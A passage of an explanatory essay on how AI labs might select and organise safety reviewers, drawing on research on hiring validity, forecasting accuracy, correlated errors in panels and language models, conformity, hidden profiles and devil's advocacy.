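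A lab mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the 1998 figures also put structured interviews above unstructured ones and work samples at the top. The dispute matters more for ability tests, which Kulikowski says predict performance better in complex jobs, and safety review is complex. However, people who apply for research jobs at leading labs have usually already completed selective degrees and hard technical work. They probably differ less in reasoning ability than most applicants do, so an ability test would separate them less well. A lab that uses several other methods may lose little by leaving ability tests out. Using the revised figures, Sackett and colleagues found that a combination of six methods had a validity of .61, which fell only to .56 without the ability test.

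### Why samples of the job beat general traits

The methods at the top of Sackett's list are specific to a job, while most of those at the bottom measure a general trait. Since the 1960s, psychologists have distinguished between a sample of the behaviour an employer wants and a sign that someone might be capable of it. An employer who relies on signs has to guess which traits the job needs and in what mixture, then hope that candidates use them at work. A conscientious person, for example, may check every reference in a risk report but never ask whether the experiment tested the right thing. A candidate who reviews a real report has to combine care, subject knowledge and suspicion as the job requires, so the employer doesn't have to guess the mixture.

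Work samples have limits too. They suit candidates who already know the work, and someone has to design them. They also tend to show what people can do for an hour while being watched, which psychologists call maximum performance. Most of a reviewer's work is typical performance, which depends more on effort, and this is the strongest reason to ask candidates about commitment.

How well a method works also varies widely between employers. For structured interviews, validity runs from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings, or from about 56 to 73 top-half performers per 100 hired. Sackett and colleagues suggest that this spread may arise because "structured interview" covers many different things, some employers take shortcuts in designing them, and studies define good performance differently. A lab therefore can't assume that asking every candidate the same ten questions in the same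 order will achieve the average validity of .42. A cautious employer might prefer a job knowledge test, which has slightly lower average validity but higher validity at the low end of its range.

### What predicted accurate forecasts

Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of judgment, because a supervisor may not know who was right. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by scoring people against what happened. The research agency of the US intelligence services started the best-known tournament in 2011, and several university teams competed. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to answer questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 of these volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over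 two years.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on these questions, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

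The Brier score partly measures calibration, which means that events a person rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Suppose 10 of 100 safety plans contain a serious error. A reviewer who gives every plan a 10% chance of an error is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the flawed ones, and has a Brier score of 0.18. Another reviewer gives 10 plans a 60% chance, 6 of which are flawed, and the other 90 about a 4% chance, 4 of which are flawed. This reviewer is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, because the percentages also separate the riskier plans from the safer ones.

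Mellers and colleagues found that accuracy in a forecasting tournament was a lasting skill. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the tournament. The researchers then looked for what correlated with accuracy.

| What they measured | Correlation with accuracy |
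| --- | --- |
| How often people updated their forecasts | .49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | .30 |
| Working in a team (assigned at random) | .30 |
| Spotting patterns (a reasoning test) | .23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | .18 and .20 |
| Training in probability (assigned at random) | .17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of judging evidence without favouring what one already believes. The low correlation is surprising, because a safety reviewer seems to need this habit. The way it was measured may partly explain the result. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.91, which left little room to tell people apart. The scale was also somewhat unreliable, but adjusting for that raises the correlation only to about .13. Job applicants would presumably rate themselves even higher,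 because it is obvious which answers sound open-minded. A lab that wants open-minded reviewers should therefore observe how candidates handle evidence rather than rely on self-ratings.

How often people updated their forecasts was by far the best single predictor of accuracy, partly because people who return to a question can use news that has come out since. The link vanished when the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, so updating doesn't identify people whose first impressions are better. It still matters for safety work, where evidence about a model keeps arriving during testing and after release. Traits measured in advance had a combined correlation of .31 with accuracy, compared with .54 for updating and time spent, so a lab can learn more from a record of what people did with evidence than from a personality test.

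### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experienced reviewers often have a strong feeling that a model is or isn't safe. Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In 2009 they worked out together when to trust such feelings. According to Mellers and colleagues, they concluded that the situation must be stable enough to learn from and the person must have opportunities to practise. Practice helps only if people find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is not a reliable sign of being correct.

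Some safety work meets these conditions. Someone trying to bypass a model's safeguards learns within minutes whether an attempt worked, and can make hundreds of attempts in a week. A biologist who suspects a dose is wrong can usually look it up. But deciding whether a model has crossed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold meets neither condition. The company makes only a few such decisions a year, each about a different model, and a wrong answer will probably go unnoticed. Being good at breaking safeguards doesn't give anyone reliable intuitions about that decision, although colleagues may assume it does. A reviewer's hunch about the threshold is a good reason to investigate further, but it shouldn't decide the outcome.

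Long experience without feedback may make judgment worse. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which intelligence analysts were more easily swayed than college students by the wording of a risky choice, possibly because they had learned bad habits at work. They also say analysts overreact to whatever mistake they were last blamed for, raising more alarms after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm. They recommend scoring analysts' accuracy over many forecasts. A lab could do some of this by having reviewers predict results that will soon be known, such as a new model's score on a virology test or how long a safeguard will withstand attack.

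### Do good forecasters agree about AI risk?

The best forecasters disagree about AI risk, so a lab cannot screen for one view of it as a rough test of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict rare and distant events, has looked for agreement and found very little. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, specialists debated for four months with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

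In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for two months and asked them to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group came substantially closer to the other. The worried participants were all specialists and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, so the gap could reflect expertise, forecasting habits or the institute's decision to recruit people who disagreed strongly.

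Over a longer period the two groups were much closer. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction or a collapse in wellbeing, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as one of the study's more thought-provoking results. The result is a problem for belief screening, because some of these sceptics would fail a question about whether dangerous AI might arrive soon even though they think AI could eventually be disastrous.

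By September 2025, enough of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had been resolved for the institute to check the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on a set of benchmarks, a figure repeated in You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The specialists had given about 25%. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how much long-run risk they expected.

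The more worried group did better on the questions about AI, which is a fair argument for screening. But the specialists also knew more about AI, which may explain the whole difference, and the few benchmarks all rose together, so they amount to little more than one observation. Short-term accuracy also doesn't prove that someone is right about 2100. The results suggest that a lab can find accurate people on both sides, and that it will lose some of them if it selects by belief.

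A lab that rejects applicants for beliefs unrelated to skill will make weaker hires on average, and the loss grows with the share of applicants it rejects. Suppose a lab hires one applicant in ten using a method with a validity of .42. Its average hire will perform at about the 77th percentile of applicants. If it first rejects half the applicants for their beliefs, it must hire one in five of the rest, and its average hire drops to about the 72nd percentile.

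### A question that rewards revision instead of belief

An interviewer can test how candidates revise a judgment, whatever their first estimate. Suppose the interviewer tells each candidate that a lab has written a plan to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and asks for the percentage chance that the plan has a serious gap. The interviewer then says that an automated checker has flagged the plan, and that the checker flags 80% of plans with such a gap and 20% of plans without one. After the candidate gives a new percentage, the interviewer adds that a colleague also flagged the plan, but did so by running the same checker on the same document. Finally, the interviewer asks what else would change the candidate's estimate.

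A flag is four times as likely when there is a gap as when there isn't, so it should multiply the odds of a gap by four. A sceptic who started at 1% should move to about 4%, and a worried candidate who started at 60% should move to about 86%. The repeated check adds no new evidence, so neither should change their estimate again.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flag | Doesn't move, or moves the wrong way | Moves the right way, but far too little or too much | Multiplies the odds by between 2 and 8 |
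| The repeated check | Treats it as new evidence | Notices the overlap but still moves | Stays put and explains why |
| What else would change the estimate | Names nothing | Asks for "more testing" | Names a result that would raise it and one that would lower it |

The sceptic and the worried candidate can both score 6 even though they disagree about the plan. A candidate who jumps from 10% to 80% has probably mistaken the checker's hit rate for the answer, and gets 1 point for the flag. A candidate who stays at 60% because "there are always gaps" gets 0 for it, even if the interviewer likes the attitude.

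Candidates could prepare for this question, but doing so would improve their judgment somewhat. In the forecasting tournament, people randomly assigned to training in probability became more accurate, whereas rehearsing an answer about worthless stock wouldn't help anyone review a safety plan. The bigger weakness is that real evidence rarely comes with stated probabilities such as 80% and 20%. The interviewer should therefore also ask about a real occasion when new evidence arrived after the candidate had committed to a judgment, and give full marks for keeping the original view if the evidence was weak. Nobody has tested this exercise, so a lab would need to compare candidates' scores with how well they later review safety plans. The lab should also withhold the candidate's first percentage from whoever makes the hiring decision, since it mostly reflects what the candidate believes.

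## When does a varied group catch more errors than a uniform one?

Choosing good reviewers one at a time doesn't guarantee a good panel, because their errors may be correlated. Simple arithmetic shows how much a lab can gain from reviewers whose errors don't coincide.

### The chance that somebody finds the flaw

Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. If n reviewers make their mistakes independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

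If the three always find and miss the same flaws, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw is 0.4, the same as for one reviewer. Most panels probably fall between this case and full independence, where the chance is 0.784. If the three act as one reviewer half the time and independently otherwise, the correlation between any two is 0.5, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.592.

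Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of correlated judgments. If each reviewer finds 40% of flaws, six independent reviewers would find 95% between them, but even a hundred reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would find only 70%, because half the time they would all make the same judgment and find only the 40% that one reviewer would.

Independent reviewers can together catch as many flaws as more skilled reviewers who tend to miss the same ones. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would each have to find 62% of flaws to match three independent reviewers who each find 40%. But if the only independent reviewers a lab can hire each find less than about 26% of flaws, it does better with correlated reviewers who each find 40%.

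Some groups catch even more flaws than they would if their members' errors were independent. Suppose half the flaws in a lab's plans are biological and half are in software. A biologist finds 80% of the biological flaws and none of the others, and a security engineer does the reverse, so each finds 40% overall. Two biologists searching separately will find 48% of all flaws. A biologist and an engineer will find 80%, more than the 64% the formula gives for two reviewers whose errors are independent. A lab can often tell from people's training which flaws they know how to look for.

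### One flag or a majority vote

The same formula applies to false alarms. If three independent reviewers each flag 10% of sound plans, then 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of sound plans will get at least one flag. A lab could reduce these false alarms by acting only when at least two reviewers flag a plan, but it would then miss more flaws.

| How the three reviewers' mistakes relate | Flaws found, any flag counts | False alarms, any flag counts | Flaws found, majority needed | False alarms, majority needed |
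| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.784 | 0.271 | 0.352 | 0.028 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.186 | 0.376 | 0.064 |
| Identical | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Suppose 10 plans in 100 contain a serious flaw. If one flag is enough to stop a plan, three independent reviewers will catch about 8 of the 10 flawed plans and also stop 24 sound ones. If a majority must flag a plan, they will catch 3 or 4 and stop 2 or 3 sound ones. The one-flag rule therefore produces about five extra false alarms for each extra flaw it catches, which is worthwhile if missing a flaw is more than five times as bad as investigating a false alarm. This is usually true of catastrophic risks, provided that a flag leads to a closer look rather than an automatic veto.

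The majority columns also show that voting can cancel the benefit of a varied panel. When each reviewer finds fewer than half the flaws, a majority vote of independent reviewers finds fewer than one reviewer would alone. Someone on a varied panel will often notice a problem that nobody else has seen, and a majority vote discards that finding. A lab that recruits a mixed panel and then takes a vote may find fewer flaws than if it had hired three people who think alike.

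### What Condorcet's theorem requires

This seems to contradict a famous argument for voting. Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others, then a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one (counting only odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties). As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes such results as the technical core of arguments that democracies make good decisions.

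If each member is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that larger groups are more likely to be wrong. A reviewer who finds 40% of flaws is wrong more often than right when a plan has a flaw, even if they are right about most plans because most plans are sound.

Correlated votes weaken the theorem even when every voter is fairly good. If voters who are right 60% of the time act as one voter half the time, a majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote. A majority can also do worse than one person. Suppose three reviewers judge 100 cases. All three are right in 50, all three are wrong in 20, and only one is right in the other 30, with each reviewer being that one 10 times. Each reviewer is right 60 times, but the majority is right only 50 times, because the one correct reviewer is outvoted in 30 cases. Discussion might correct some of those errors,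 although groups tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the jury theorem's two requirements, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. The virologists on a safety panel, for example, become competent by studying the same viruses and reading the same papers, so they will tend to make the same mistakes when those papers are misleading. A lab can't remove this correlation without also removing the expertise.

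### Can diversity matter more than ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their computer simulation, a team picked at random beat a team of the best individual performers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with slightly different settings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where higher points are better answers. Each problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 12, 4, 5 checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It does the same with 4 and 5 steps, then repeats the list until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, the next solver starts where the previous one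 got stuck, and they take turns until nobody can improve the answer.

The nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and nine random ones reached 94.82. The gap was small, but the random team won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers lost because they were so similar. On one loop, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the result, and Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". In 2014 the mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem was wrong as stated and nearly empty once corrected, because it relies on an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, which no employer has. Suppose there are six different solvers, and a random team of 50 is drawn from them with repeats allowed, while a selected team is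 made up of the best 50 out of 10,000 drawn the same way. The selected team will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The random team will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption never all get stuck together, so it wins because it contains everybody, including the best solver.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but thought it showed the benefits of randomness, a familiar tool in computer science, rather than of diversity. Teams built to differ as much as possible did worse than the median of 200 random teams, when they should have done better if diversity were the cause.

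Page replied in 2015. According to Grim and colleagues, an extra condition about ties easily repairs the error in the theorem, and some kinds of diverse team regularly beat random ones, which answers one of Thompson's main points about the simulation. They also cite a 2017 reply by Kuehn, which argues that the remaining objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply and changes the assumptions to produce an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". Thompson seems right that the original theorem is no use to an employer. The simulation holds up better, but it leaves out two things that matter for safety review.

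Skill usually carries over from one problem to the next, but in the simulation the heights are completely random, so the solvers who do best on one loop are merely lucky. All the best solvers on one loop used the numbers 4 and 12, and none of the best solvers on the next two loops used either. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, solvers who did well on one problem tended to do well on others, and teams of these experts typically beat the more diverse teams. Safety review is probably closer to this second version. Accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, and a reviewer who is good at spotting badly designed experiments in one risk report should be good at it in the next.

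The simulation also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer as soon as someone reaches it, because all the solvers can see the heights. This is fairly realistic when the error is a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten. It is unrealistic when someone doubts whether a 16-hour exercise resembles a weapons programme, because a colleague who doesn't share the doubt may hear it and not think the panel has learned anything.

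*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. Research on human groups gives a rough guide. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity matters more when a group has to estimate a quantity, and ability matters more when it has to solve a hard technical problem. A safety panel does both, so it should gain more from variety when estimating how likely an attack is, and more from skill when checking whether a safeguard works as its designers say.

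### How mixed teams perform at work

In real organisations, the average difference in performance between varied and uniform teams is tiny. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in 13 languages. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012) had earlier combined 612 results from 146 studies.

| How team members differ | Correlation with performance, van Dijk and colleagues | Correlation with performance, Wallrich and colleagues | Middle 80% of true correlations (2024) |
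| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic, such as gender, age and ethnicity | −.02 | .014 | −.18 to .21 |
| Cognitive, such as education, personality and values | −.01 | .020 | −.17 to .21 |
| Job-related, such as professional role and time in the job | .05 | .042 | −.15 to .23 |

A correlation of .042 means that about 51 of every 100 teams in the more varied half are also in the better-performing half, compared with 50 if variety made no difference. Only the job-related figure was distinguishable from zero in 2012, while all three were in 2024. But the 2024 figures were all well below .1, and Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything under that level as insubstantial. Individual results vary far more than the averages. In the middle 80% of results for all kinds of diversity, the number of more varied teams in the better-performing half ranges from 45 of every 100, clearly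 worse than the less varied teams, to 57, clearly better.

These averages suggest that a lab can't reliably improve a team by making it more varied or by hiring people who resemble one another. Differences in personal values had no significant link with performance, which fits the finding by Arthur and colleagues that a person's match with an organisation only weakly predicts how well they do the job.

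There is much less evidence on shared factual beliefs. Most of the differences that Wallrich and colleagues counted as cognitive were in education level or degree subject, and neither is a good guide to someone's views on AI. Differences in degree subject and professional role had small positive links with performance, while differences in age, ethnicity and education level had no significant link. The example of the biologist and the engineer would predict roughly this pattern, but with much larger effects.

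Variety helped slightly more in work that resembles safety review. Its correlation with performance was .058 for research and development teams and .020 for other teams, and it also rose with the complexity of the task when members differed in thinking or job. None of these effects was large. But the studies measured general team performance, productivity or innovation, often through a manager's rating, and 43% of the results came from top management teams, some of them judged by their company's profits. A management team has to agree on a plan and carry it out together, so friction between its members hurts its performance. Reviewers who work separately and can each report a problem don't need to agree, so they may get more of the benefit of variety with less of the friction. This is an inference, because none of the studies measured how many errors a team caught.

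The best evidence on mixed beliefs comes from Wikipedia, where editors with opposing politics must share one article on each subject. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by how much the editor had written on liberal and conservative topics, and measured a group's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores. An algorithm rated each article's quality on a six-step scale from "stub" to "featured article".

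Articles edited by more politically polarised groups tended to have higher quality ratings. After the researchers allowed for article length and the number of edits and editors, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. One unit is a large change, the difference between a group with identical politics and a group split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and a rise of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.12 for politics and 1.03 for the other subjects.

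The discussion pages suggest why polarised groups did better. The most polarised third of groups covered a 5.6% narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, with a 23.4% more varied vocabulary, so they argued about fewer things from more angles. Their debates were longer but less abusive, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. In a survey, editors said the worst conflicts occurred when one person tried to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and these often ended in a ban. A lab that adds one sceptic to a like-minded panel may therefore create conflict without catching more errors.

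Shi and colleagues warn that they can't show polarisation caused the better articles, because editors chose what to work on. People willing to work with political opponents may simply be better editors. The measurements are also rough. The quality algorithm picked the right step 63% of the time, and editors' political scores correlated only .35 with the party they said they supported. Even so, the pattern was strongest where politics bore most directly on the subject. By the same logic, a safety panel would gain most from members who disagree about AI risk itself, and less from members who differ in ways that have little to do with the question.

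### When reviewers ask the same AI model

Members of a varied panel can still make the same mistakes if they all consult the same language model. Using several models does not fully solve this, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how more than 350 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

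Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the errors that accurate models share may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. But such mistakes can't easily explain why two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

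*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because they make almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three models each found 40% of the flaws in safety plans, and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, together they would find about 49%.

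Labs have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which should make fewer mistakes. The finding that accurate models share more of their errors suggests the remaining mistakes could overlap at least as much. However, neither study tested this on the models reviewers use now.

Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. A lab that uses its own model both to help write a risk report and to check it should therefore expect the model to miss some of its own errors.

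A good model can make a panel catch fewer flaws even when it helps each reviewer catch more. Suppose three independent reviewers each find 40% of flaws, and a new model finds 60%. If all three give the same half of their plans to the model and accept its answer, each now finds 50% of flaws. But the panel's combined rate falls from 78% to 69%, because on half the plans all three reviewers give the model's answer. If the reviewers instead check every plan themselves and write down what they find before running the model, the panel finds 91%, provided that the model's mistakes are independent of theirs.

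## Does dissent have to be sincere to improve a decision?

A varied panel catches more flaws only if the reviewer who notices a problem says so and the others take it seriously. A lab that wants dissent can recruit people who really disagree (sincere dissent) or appoint a devil's advocate, who is told to argue a view whether or not they hold it (assigned dissent). Appointing a devil's advocate is easier, and it lets the lab keep hiring people who think alike.

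### What one ally changes

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine male college students to each say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone get this wrong less than 1% of the time. But all but one student in each group were working for Asch, who had told them to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the 123 students who didn't know this gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the group, and some did nearly every time.

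Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right, much as Ivan Vendrov did at Anthropic. Others suspected that the group was mistaken but went along anyway. A few of those who held out came to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. A lab should want reviewers who do the same. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present such findings, points out that roughly two-thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, so such reviewers may be less rare than the experiment's reputation suggests.

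A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their previous level. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter was wrong and chose a line further off than the majority's. A reviewer who raises a poor objection may therefore make it easier for a colleague to raise a good one. When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, people gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

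In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. They also asked political questions, which are closer to safety judgments because nobody can check the answer by looking. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

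Intelligence and self-esteem did not clearly predict who would give in. Openness to experience did, but Franzen and Mader measured it with only two questions and want others to confirm the result. A lab therefore can't count on personality tests to find people who resist pressure. Making sure doubters aren't alone looks more promising, although these participants were students among strangers, and colleagues might find it easier or harder to disagree.

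### Evidence that stays scattered

A panel can also go wrong when nobody feels any pressure, because each member holds a different part of the evidence. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, using a task that psychologists now call a hidden profile. Their illustration has seven facts favouring one option and four favouring another. Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model, and all the findings are equally important.

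| Who knows the findings | For release | Against release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three reviewers | 4 | 1 |
| Only the biologist | 0 | 2 |
| Only the security engineer | 0 | 2 |
| Only the policy specialist | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

Each of the three reviewers knows four findings for release and three against, so they all arrive in favour. If they pooled their findings, they would see that seven are against release and four are for it.

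Discussion often fails to bring this out, because three people can mention a shared finding and only one can mention an unshared one. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any finding they know. A shared finding will come up 66% of the time and an unshared one 30% of the time. On average, the panel will hear 2.6 findings for release and 2.5 against, so the evidence will seem balanced. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think, which in this case would tilt the discussion towards release.

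Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose a student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among members to create a hidden profile, only 18% did (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*). A later meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups confirmed the pattern, finding that groups spend most of their time on information that members already share (Jarrett, 2009, *How to improve group decision making*).

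In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. They tried to create it by giving members conflicting information, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this produced the intended mix of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups.

### When everyone is wrong in different ways

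Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking students for their opinions first and then forming groups of three. The students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best one had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only part of this information, which showed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

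| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Had all the information from the start | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts. The longer discussions helped because members brought up more about the candidate most of them had dismissed. One dissenter in a group of three was as useful as a three-way split.

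The finding that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong is the more surprising one, but the evidence for it is weaker. Of the groups whose members were all wrong at first, 12 of the 46 that disagreed chose correctly, compared with 2 of the 28 that were unanimous. If one more unanimous group had chosen correctly, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The evidence that it helps to include someone who is already right is much stronger, although more than a third of the groups with such a member still failed to choose the right answer.

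Full information worked better than any kind of disagreement. A lab should therefore give every reviewer all the evidence before it worries about who will object. It can't share everything, because some of what a virologist knows about a test result isn't written down, and the virologist may not realise that the others don't know it.

### Nemeth's comparison of real and assigned dissent

None of the groups in that experiment had a devil's advocate. In two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter. She describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were prewritten,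 and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was her own opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote their thoughts about the case. Those who believed the dissenter was sincere considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their original position, as if to convince themselves they had been right.

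The other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate disagreed with the position she argued and that another agreed with it, but they did not know the third's real view. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates, including the one who believed her own arguments.

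Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. If so, a lab could hire a real sceptic and lose much of the benefit by introducing them as the panel's official devil's advocate.

Both experiments measured what ideas people came up with, not whether they reached the right decision. Someone who lists more solutions to a management problem may not find more errors in a safety plan. Nemeth's account also doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences, so it is better evidence that sincerity matters than of how much it matters.

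The "sincere" dissenters were also following a script, as were Asch's allies. The difference was whether the listeners believed them. Scripted dissent can convince strangers for an hour, but colleagues learn over years who means what they say, so in practice a lab would probably need sincere dissenters.

### Why structured methods still help

Management researchers have had more success with assigned dissent, mainly studying two methods. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose an alternative plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates both. In 1986 David Schweiger and two colleagues found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic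 decision-making*, found that groups using these methods did significantly better than the average of their own members, and concluded that the methods make better use of what each member can do.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). It remains unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Groups in Schweiger's 1986 study identified better assumptions with dialectical inquiry, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite in 25 groups, although devil's advocacy took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

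*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports the finding that conflicts most directly with Nemeth's view. On a task with a best answer, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed it freely. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to find.

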